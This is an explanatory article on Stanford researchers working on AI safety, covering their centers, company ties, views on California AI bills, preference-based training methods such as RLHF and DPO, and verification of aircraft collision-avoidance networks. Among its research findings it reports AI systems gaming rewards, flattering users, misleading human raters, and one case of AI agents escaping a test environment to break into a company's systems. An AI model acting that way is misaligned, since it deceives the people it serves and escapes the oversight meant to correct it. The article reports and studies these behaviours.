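# Stanford computer science faculty whose research bears on AI safety and alignment

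## Who the researchers are and what they say about AI risk

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, and alignment is the part concerned with whether a system does what people intend. Fifteen Stanford University professors, most of them computer scientists, do research that bears on AI safety. They came to it from fields that include aircraft collision avoidance, robotics and the psychology of language. Only six are on the roster of the university's Center for AI Safety.

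A few terms recur in their work. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots are language models with further training. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action or reply in each situation. For example, a robot's policy might turn a camera image into an arm movement. A reward function is a formula that scores behavior, and training pushes the policy toward high scores, which causes problems if the formula omits something its designers cared about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives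 in use, as when a self-driving car trained in California has to drive in snow.

The last column of the table lists company roles that are public knowledge, and it is not complete.

| Person | Lab or center | Research subject | Company role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Barrett | Center for AI Safety (co-director) | Formal verification, automated reasoning | |
| Michael Bernstein | Human-Computer Interaction Group | Social computing, simulated people | Simile, co-founder |
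| Emma Brunskill | Center for AI Safety (affiliate) | Learning good decisions from limited data | |
| Chelsea Finn | IRIS Lab | Robot learning | Physical Intelligence, co-founder |
| Noah Goodman | Computation and Cognition Lab | Human and machine reasoning | humans&, co-founder |
| Tatsu Hashimoto | Natural Language Processing Group | Reliability of language models | |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory; Center for AI Safety (co-director) | Decisions under uncertainty, validation | |
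| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford Trustworthy AI Research | Fairness, robustness, measurement | Virtue AI, co-founder |
| Fei-Fei Li | Institute for Human-Centered AI (founding director) | Computer vision | World Labs, co-founder |
| Percy Liang | Center for Research on Foundation Models (director) | Evaluation and open development of models | Together AI and Simile, co-founder |
| Tengyu Ma | Machine Learning Group | Theory of machine learning | Voyage AI, founder (MongoDB bought it) |
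| Christopher Manning | Natural Language Processing Group | Language and neural networks | AIX Ventures, Moonlake |
| Christopher Potts | Natural Language Processing Group | Meaning, and the inner workings of models | |
| Dorsa Sadigh | ILIAD Lab | Robots that interact with people | |
| Diyi Yang | Social and Language Technologies Lab | Social uses and effects of language models | |

"Computer science faculty" fits the group loosely. Kochenderfer's main post is in aeronautics and astronautics, and Potts's is in linguistics. Both hold their computer science titles "by courtesy", Stanford's phrase for a secondary appointment. Goodman joined Stanford as a psychologist in 2010 and received a joint appointment in computer science in 2017, according to *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*.

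### The Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety probably opened in 2018, though its brochures give no founding year. An early, undated brochure lists a team of four professors: Barrett, Kochenderfer, Sadigh and David Dill. Dill, now emeritus, works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given range. The early program had three topics, which were formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency, with no separate topic for language models.

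The center has since broadened considerably. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists three co-directors, Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who works on navigation systems in the aeronautics department. Its eighteen affiliated faculty include four more of the fifteen, Brunskill, Koyejo, Sadigh and Yang, as well as a psychiatrist, a political philosopher and a professor of infectious diseases who also co-directs the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

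Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate members, divides the research into five areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and surgical robots
- verification, validation and assurance
- the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks
- collaboration between people and AI, and human oversight
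- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

*Advancing Safe & Trustworthy AI*, on the center's website, gives a different list of five topics. It keeps the three original topics and adds governance and human-AI interaction, but has no separate heading for foundation models. The difference is probably a matter of presentation, but it fits the center's history, since its founders worked on machines that can crash and research on what chatbots tell people came later.

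In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer acknowledged that "safety" means somewhat different things in aviation and for chatbots. Aviation engineers define it physically, as avoiding "metal hitting metal". For a chatbot, someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. His example was a system that should explain why flint makes sparks but refuse to give detailed instructions for a bomb. A proof or a test needs a stated property to check, and it is much harder to specify which answers are harmful than to specify what counts as a collision.

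Companies pay for part of this work through memberships in the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which cost $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year. The early brochure listed two levels, at $100,000 and $300,000. The $50,000 membership includes invitations to events and display of the company's logo. The $150,000 level adds engagement with one research theme and access to students for recruitment, and the $300,000 level covers two themes and several research groups. The center lists Torc Robotics and Accenture as core members and the Japanese firm NRI as an associate. Its federal sponsors are the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Ford, Siemens, IBM and GE Global Research have also sponsored it, as have Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, two funders with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk.

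The center's promises to these members are in some tension. In its 2026 brochure, it promises "direct influence on research direction" and lets top-tier members help define flagship projects. A member may also ask that extra money support a particular area or a named professor, although the program director decides the allocation. But the center shares all results of member-funded research with every member and the public, and it releases its software as open source. In its early brochure, it also cites the university's rule that faculty choose their own topics and methods. These promises are compatible because sponsors can influence which questions are studied without controlling the findings. However, the publication rules don't provide funding for questions that no sponsor wants to pay for.

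### HAI, CRFM and the review of grants

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is much larger, drawing on all seven of the university's schools, and safety is only one of its research areas. It opened in March 2019 with Li among its founding directors. According to Stanford HAI's *About*, the computer scientist James Landay became its director in 2026, the year it merged with Stanford Data Science, and Li became special adviser on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) began within HAI in 2021 under Liang, who still directs it. It first published a long report on the opportunities and risks of foundation models, and later produced HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, and an index of how much developers disclose about their models.

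HAI also funds research, on the unusual condition that applicants go through an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein and five colleagues designed the review and described it in a 2021 paper of that name in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. University ethics boards normally consider the risks to a study's participants, but not what happens to everyone else if the research succeeds. The review requires applicants to describe the risks their project could pose to society and what they plan to do about them. After HAI selects the proposals it wants to fund on merit, an interdisciplinary panel reads these statements and either approves them or sends the researchers questions and suggestions. HAI releases the money only when that exchange is finished.

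In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey afterward, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports from people who had just applied for funding, so they are weak evidence that the review made any harm less likely. They do show that a funder can require the review without strong opposition from researchers. The review covers only research that applicants ask a participating funder to support, so it excludes anything a professor does at a company.

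### Company ties

That gap matters more than it did in 2021, because at least eight of the fifteen have founded, joined or invested in AI companies. Three of them have ties to Simile, which uses AI agents to simulate human behavior. Bernstein and Liang founded it with Joon Sung Park, who had led their joint research on "generative agents", simulated townspeople controlled by a language model. Li invested in it. In its launch announcement, *The Simulation Company*, Simile reported $100 million in funding and said that customers already used its product to rehearse earnings calls and test policy changes. It later raised more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by Bain Capital Ventures, one of its investors. Bernstein wrote on his Stanford page that he was on leave until fall 2026 because of his role as co-founder.

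Goodman's company, humans&, is even bigger. He founded it with four others, who came from Anthropic, xAI and Google. Johnivan (2026) reported in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* that it raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion before it had a public product. Goodman worked on AI safety and language model training at Google DeepMind from 2024, according to *Noah Goodman*, his profile page at LawZero, the safety nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

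Finn's Physical Intelligence develops general-purpose models for robots, and Li's World Labs develops models of three-dimensional space. The database company MongoDB bought Ma's Voyage AI in 2025. Manning is a partner at AIX Ventures, which invests in AI startups. He also works with Moonlake, an AI startup. Liang co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power for running and training open models. Koyejo's Virtue AI sells safety testing and protection for AI systems.

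Such ties could bias a researcher's judgment. A professor who measures the safety of models and also sells safety testing has a financial interest in which risks buyers take seriously. One who owns part of an AI developer has an interest in light regulation, or in regulation that burdens competitors more. None of this shows that any of the eight has slanted a result, and their views may have come before the ties, since people start companies around things they already believe.

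Stanford's main safeguard is its policy on conflicts of commitment and interest. Faculty must disclose relevant outside interests to the university every year. They may consult for no more than 13 days in an academic quarter, and while on full-time duty they may not take on significant management responsibilities elsewhere, which is one reason founders go on leave. The required disclosures go to the university, so a reader of a paper or an opinion article still depends on what the author chooses to disclose there.

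### Li and the California bills

Li has taken part in debates over regulation more visibly than any of the others. In August 2024 she published an article in *Fortune* against SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down, and to take reasonable care to keep it from causing or enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

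She made three main objections. The bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which no developer can fully foresee. The shutdown requirement would deter companies from releasing models openly, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Universities and small firms, which she called "little tech", would suffer most, because they rely on the open models that large companies give away. She also thought the bill would do little about the harms she considered real, including bias and deepfakes.

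Bengio answered her in the same magazine that month, and the text of the bill supports her critics on several points. No university spends $100 million training a model, so the duties would not have applied to academics. The shutdown clause covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have breached it by failing to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Amendments later in August, after Li's article appeared, also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a covered model. A developer who had taken reasonable care would have had a defense against liability, and courts already apply a similar standard to makers of other dangerous products.

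Only Li's argument about the bill's indirect effect holds up. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, gives up control over later changes to it, but SB 1047 would still have required the company to take reasonable care about some of those changes. A cautious legal department might have advised against release, and academics would then have lost a model they were free to use under the bill. We don't know whether companies would have reacted that way, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Li also had an interest in the outcome because Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, was an investor in World Labs.

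After the veto, Newsom asked Li to help the state find another approach. She led the work with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It recommends that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report serious incidents. Unlike Li's 2024 article, it also argues that lawmakers should consider harms nobody has yet observed, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The group was not sure that the most extreme warnings about AI are right, but it held that inaction would be very harmful if they are.

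Li's position had changed less than this may suggest, because her 2024 objections were to liability and to control over models after release, while the 2025 report concentrates on information. In February 2025, before the report, she asked governments in a *Financial Times* article to base AI policy on science, not science fiction. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a California law along the lines of the report. Li's language in 2026 has been broad. In a statement on the Stanford HAI website, she calls AI "a civilizational technology" and names human dignity and agency as the institute's guide, but mentions no particular rule or danger.

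### Other public positions

Manning has been blunter about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably final. In a mid-2023 Twitter post, he complained of two loud camps. He said one evoked existential risk and so distracted people from real harms while developing AI at full speed, and the other saw faults and dangers everywhere. He placed most people in the field in a "quiet middle" that takes the risks seriously and expects careful engineering and regulation to contain them, as happened with electricity, cars and planes. The comparison is weak because engineers made planes safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if everyone else survives them. People who worry about extinction deny that everyone else would survive an AI disaster. The post is also more than three years old and predates systems that work for long periods without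 a person watching.

Kochenderfer also draws on the history of aviation, but he is more cautious than Manning. Before Stanford he worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where his research led to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and recommends how to avoid them. When he spoke to Stanford HAI in May 2025, he stressed that flying became safe gradually, through decades of small steps that involved accepting some risk. He praised the robotaxi company Waymo for starting in a few places and widening its service as it learned. His general worry about AI was that people would become "prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood", and he said this had prompted the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*. He also observed that researchers had put relatively little effort into rigorously evaluating systems before release. If he is right about aviation, the analogy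 that reassures Manning applies only to technology introduced gradually, and chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years.

Percy Liang aims to make foundation models more accessible through open source and more understandable through rigorous benchmarking, according to his Stanford faculty profile. He pursues this through Marin, a project that "aims to build frontier models fully in the open", according to Common Crawl's page about him. On his own page, he asks people who want to do research with him to join Marin. His most direct contribution on risk is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), written with Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others. They argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They found too little research to assess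 the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

The usual objection to open models is that their release cannot be undone. A company can correct a model that it runs on its own servers, but anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy and keep it. The marginal-risk argument does not remove this objection, and marginal risk changes as models improve, so a reassuring estimate for the models of 2024 does not carry over to those of 2026. But openness can also help safety, because outside researchers need access to a model to test it and take it apart, and much of the Stanford research on how models work depends on that access. Liang has a commercial reason to favor open models as well, since he has a stake in Together AI.

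Goodman (noahdgoodman on X) announced his company in a January 2026 post, writing that "at a time of tumult and danger, humanity needs a humanist AI". He did not say which dangers he meant, and the post was also a product launch, so it is weak evidence of his views on risk.

In September 2026, Yang joined the physicist Surya Ganguli and the political scientist Rob Reich on an HAI panel, which Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes. The discussion opened with a case in which AI agents from OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yang pointed out that researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its objective through a shortcut instead of doing the task, but the scale and complexity of the coordination struck her. Hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period,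 which to her revealed how little researchers understand about the incentives that shape the behavior of groups of AI systems.

Reich was more troubled by what looked like deliberate deception. His concern calls for research into what goes on inside a model, while hers calls for studying many models at once. Hers is also harder to study with the field's usual methods, since most benchmarks score one model at a time, and agents that each pass could still behave badly together.

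## Training robots and language models on human judgments

People often find it hard to write down what they want from a machine but easy to say which of two results they prefer. Researchers call records of such choices preference data. Sadigh used this data to teach robots what people want, and Finn, Manning and Hashimoto have done much of their best-known work on its use in language models. Goodman studies how far a model can improve without preference data, when it has only a correct answer to check against.

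### Robots that learn from comparisons

Sadigh developed her method at the University of California, Berkeley, before she joined Stanford. Roboticists could already learn a reward function from demonstrations, but few people can coordinate a robot arm with seven joints. Drivers can only show a car how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead.

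The method assumes that a person scores a trajectory, meaning a sequence of movements, by adding up a few features, each multiplied by a weight. The driving experiments used five: distance from the edge of the road, staying in lane, speed, heading, and distance from another car. The designers choose the features, and the program has to learn the weights. It shows a person two short trajectories, A and B, and the person picks one. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the method treats the choice as a matter of probability:

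P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R is the total reward of a trajectory. If the two rewards are equal, each trajectory has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the trajectory with the higher reward has about a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has about a 95 percent chance.

At first, the program treats all combinations of weights as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way. It then builds the next pair so that either answer will rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible.

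Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the tests. With a simulated user whose true weights were known, the method got closer to those weights than versions that chose scenarios at random or searched a fixed set of pairs. Real people then answered ten questions each, starting from a reference set of weights. They preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh blamed the limited features and the simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to move anyone's weights far from the starting point.

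Two years later, her Stanford group found a flaw in the rule for choosing questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the highest-scoring question under the 2017 rule is a pair of identical trajectories. A person would choose between them at random, whatever the person's weights. The rule counts that answer as ruling out half the possibilities, although it contains no information. The method had worked only because the search usually got stuck on a question that scored lower but was more useful.

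In a less extreme version of the problem, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, which nobody can tell apart. The group's replacement rule favors questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. Under the rule, the robot also stops asking once the burden of another question would outweigh its value. In simulations the robot learned faster, and users found the questions easier.

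Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) later dropped the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, which let it take a much wider range of shapes. People also want different things, so the summary of Sadigh's project *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems*, funded by a $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, proposes to represent a population by a mixture of reward functions instead of a single one.

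Robotics has since moved toward large models trained on many demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations matters more. Hejna, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), score each demonstration by whether its actions are varied across situations but predictable within one, so that developers can drop the poor ones. In November 2025, Finn's company, Physical Intelligence, released π*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections from people who take over when it goes wrong. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. These corrections give a robot more information than a choice between two trajectories, but they require a skilled person to watch it.

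### From RLHF to DPO

The formula for a person's choice is much older than Sadigh's work. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, and it is also the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots usable. Developers begin with a language model that they have already trained to imitate good answers, and then take three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this many thousands of times.
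2. They train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step penalizes the language model for moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, it would drift toward answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty.

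RLHF is expensive and often unstable, because developers must keep several large networks running and generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Finn and Manning are among the authors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on an older mathematical result, that the ideal outcome of the third step has an exact formula. For a given question, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and let π_ref(y) be the probability under the reference model. The best policy is then

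π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward. So the best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high rewards. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to calculate, because it requires a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one question. Solving for the reward gives

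r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The last term is a constant for each question. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. That leaves a prediction of the person's choice that depends on nothing but the two models' probabilities, and developers can train the language model directly to make that prediction accurate. The loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is

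loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of other answer))

where σ is the logistic function from Sadigh's formula and a log-ratio is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give the other. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by beta gives 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the two models were identical. If the log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.854, and the pair would have a stronger effect on training.

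In the original experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to summaries written by people about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the standard form of RLHF. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. The results were encouraging for a much simpler method, but the largest model had only 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the paper left open whether DPO would still perform well under heavier training.

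Hejna, Rafailov, Finn, Sadigh and others brought the idea back to robotics in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2024), adapting it to tasks with many steps. They assumed that people judge a stretch of behavior by how far it falls short of the best available actions, rather than by its total reward. This assumption again made reinforcement learning unnecessary.

### What later tests of DPO found

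RLHF has a well-known weakness called over-optimization. A reward model only imitates human judgment, so a language model that trains against it for too long begins to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second to imitate it. As a language model trained against the second reward model, its scores from that model kept rising, while its scores from the first eventually fell.

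DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu, Finn and colleagues trained models of three sizes with DPO and two similar methods. The quality of the answers rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The decline was worst in small models, which were also more likely to learn to favor longer answers, but correcting for length did not eliminate it. How well a DPO model ranked pairs of answers hardly predicted how good its own answers were, so developers cannot rely on the training statistics to decide when to stop training.

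The other weakness of ordinary DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, which looks less and less like the model's own writing as training goes on. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), also co-written by Finn, found that training on fresh answers from the current model generally improves results. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues made the clearest comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). At Meta, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to a baseline's, correcting for length.

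| Training method | Win rate on open-ended questions | Correct answers on a math test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO with fixed answers | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO with fresh answers at every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 58.1% |

So the main disadvantage of ordinary DPO was its stale data, not the missing reward model. Refreshing the answers every ten steps worked nearly as well as refreshing them every step. These results come from one model and a handful of tests, so they may not hold for much larger systems, but the gap is large.

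RLHF does better than DPO in practice, which is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information than the preference data used to train it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods reach the same solution under ideal assumptions. They argue that RLHF does better in practice because recognizing a good answer is often easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn the easier skill from limited data and then guide the language model's search for answers. Their evidence favors this explanation over several rivals but does not prove it.

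DPO is now usually one of several training stages. In the standard sequence described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers train a model to imitate good answers, then use RLHF or DPO on preferences, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, follow this order with DPO in the middle. Developers also use DPO to train agents with fewer resources than reinforcement learning requires. *OffSeeker* (2026) used about 21,000 preference pairs to train an agent for online research without any live interaction during that stage. Versions of DPO that use answers generated during training have become common enough that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats them as a bridge between fixed-data DPO and full reinforcement learning.

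The term "preference" now also covers pairs of answers that nobody compared. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user regardless of the truth, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the large-and-small-model pairs, so the choice of data was at least partly responsible.

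### Whose judgments

Hashimoto had earlier studied models that work well on average but badly for minority groups, and much of his research on chatbots concerns the related question of whose judgments they learn. That research began in March 2023, when he, Liang and several students released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to imitate an OpenAI model, using 52,000 examples that model had written. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison by the developers, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model. They took down the public demo within days, citing its cost and Alpaca's tendency to make things up.

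Alpaca learned from example answers rather than preferences because collecting human comparisons was still too expensive for most universities. AlpacaFarm, which the group released two months later, replaced the human judges with prompted language models at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The simulated judges agreed with the human majority about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 66 percent for individual people, who often disagree about which of two reasonable answers is better. A single consistent AI judge did not reproduce the over-optimization that occurs with human judges. It appeared only when the group varied the simulated judges and added random errors to the labels.

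AI judges share some human weaknesses, including a bias toward long answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the wider problem that reward models tend to learn what accompanies approval instead of what causes it. On AlpacaEval, the group's automatic test, one version of GPT-4 scored 23 percent when told to be brief and 64 percent when told to be wordy. In 2024 Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of length from that of quality, and used it to estimate the score if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same instructions moved the score only between 42 and 52 percent, and the rankings agreed better with those from human votes. The correction deals only with length, and a judge may have other, unmeasured biases.

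Agreement with the average judge also doesn't show who the judges are. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, including Liang and Hashimoto, studied this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Those trained on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. One OpenAI model expressed approval of Joe Biden with more than 99 percent probability, far more uniformly than any real group. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

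The cause is uncertain. Casper, Davies and colleagues point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that OpenAI selected its raters partly for agreement with its researchers. About half of those raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. The models in OpinionQA are also long out of date, and a forced choice on a survey may not predict what a chatbot says in ordinary conversation. It is also not obvious that a model should match public opinion, which is sometimes wrong about facts. But a developer who collects preferences has to decide whose to collect, and averaging over raters hides that decision.

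### Learning from checked answers

Some tasks have correct answers, so a model can be trained on them without people's opinions. Goodman and his students used such tasks in *STaR* (2022), short for "self-taught reasoner". The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a rationale, or chain of reasoning, and an answer for each question in a large set. The program keeps the rationales that led to correct answers. For each wrong answer, it gives the model the correct one as a hint and has the model write a new rationale. It then retrains the original model on all the rationales that led to correct answers, and repeats the process with the improved model.

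A 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR scored 72.5 percent on a test of common-sense questions. The same model scored 60 percent when trained on answers alone, and a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size scored 73 percent. On school math problems, STaR nearly doubled the model's score, from 5.8 to 10.7 percent, but the result was still poor. A follow-up, *Quiet-STaR* (2024), trained a model to generate short rationales while it read ordinary text, which improved its answers to questions it had not trained on.

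Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model sometimes produces already. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Goodman and colleagues gave two models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen already showed four habits more often than Llama did: checking its work, backing up after a mistake, setting smaller goals, and reasoning backward from the target. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on a few examples of these habits, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. This is good evidence that the habits, not the correct solutions, made the difference.

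*s1* (2025), which Hashimoto and Liang co-wrote, fits this result. Training on only 1,000 questions with detailed reasoning from a Google model was enough to make a 32-billion-parameter model strong at competition math. The base model presumably had most of the ability already.

The last stage of today's training sequence uses the same principle as STaR, but with reinforcement learning instead of repeated retraining. Its appeal is that a program checks the answers, so flattery is unlikely to raise a model's score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers preferred this method to RLHF because every task had a clear check and they could avoid a reward model whose errors might outweigh the useful signal.

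But checking a model's answer does not check its reasoning. A model can guess correctly, make two mistakes that cancel out, or write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and training will reward all three. With STaR's hints, a model given the answer can also learn to justify it without working it out. This matters for safety if people intend to read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted. And many of the things people want from a chatbot, such as tact or sound advice, can't be checked against a correct answer.

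### The limits of human feedback

Developers still depend on human judgment, or on AI imitations of it, for those things. Casper and colleagues, including Sadigh, divided the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could reduce and those that no form of RLHF can solve. The first group includes careless or unrepresentative raters and raters who cannot see enough. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

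The harder problems remain even when raters are careful and have all the information. People are bad at judging difficult work. In one study the paper cites, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Training rewards raters' approval, so it also rewards a model for wrong answers that seem right.

Evidence for that last point has grown since 2023. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that RLHF made the models they tested more convincing but no better at the tasks. People checking the answers under time pressure became 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong ones on reading questions and 18 points more likely on programming. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings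 had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Developers have responded in three main ways, each of which helps with only part of the problem. Training on checkable tasks removes the need for human raters, but only where a reliable check exists. AI feedback is cheap and consistent, but the AI judge's standards come from people or another model, and it can pass on their mistakes. The most direct response is to help the raters. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code, and people who used it did better than people without it about 60 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported some errors that didn't exist, so raters had to check its criticisms too.

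## Proving and testing that a system is safe before it is used

Training on human judgments makes good behavior more likely, but it gives no assurance about situations that never came up in training. Makers of aircraft equipment need that assurance before anyone flies with their equipment. Kochenderfer's and Barrett's groups have spent years working on one aircraft system, and their work shows how much proofs and tests can establish about a system's safety.

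### An aircraft system in 45 networks

ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that grew out of Kochenderfer's research, gets its advice from a probabilistic model of flight. The model gives the chances of where two aircraft will be a moment after each possible advisory. Its designers attach a high cost to a near-collision and small costs to unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming then finds the best advisory by starting at the last moment before a possible collision and working backward. The score of advisory a in situation s is

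Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest score in s′)

where s′ stands for each situation that could come next, and a low score is good. Each step is simple arithmetic, because the later scores are already known, but there are so many situations that the results fill a huge table.

For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft hardware. Kochenderfer and colleagues trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it, which need less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks did as well as the table in simulation, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), which Kochenderfer co-wrote. But a network also gives an answer for every point between the table's entries, and no number of simulated flights can cover them all.

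### Proof by cases

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues, including Dill and Kochenderfer, set out to check all those points at once. Their program is an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. To prove a property of a network, they use the solver to search for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the chosen range.

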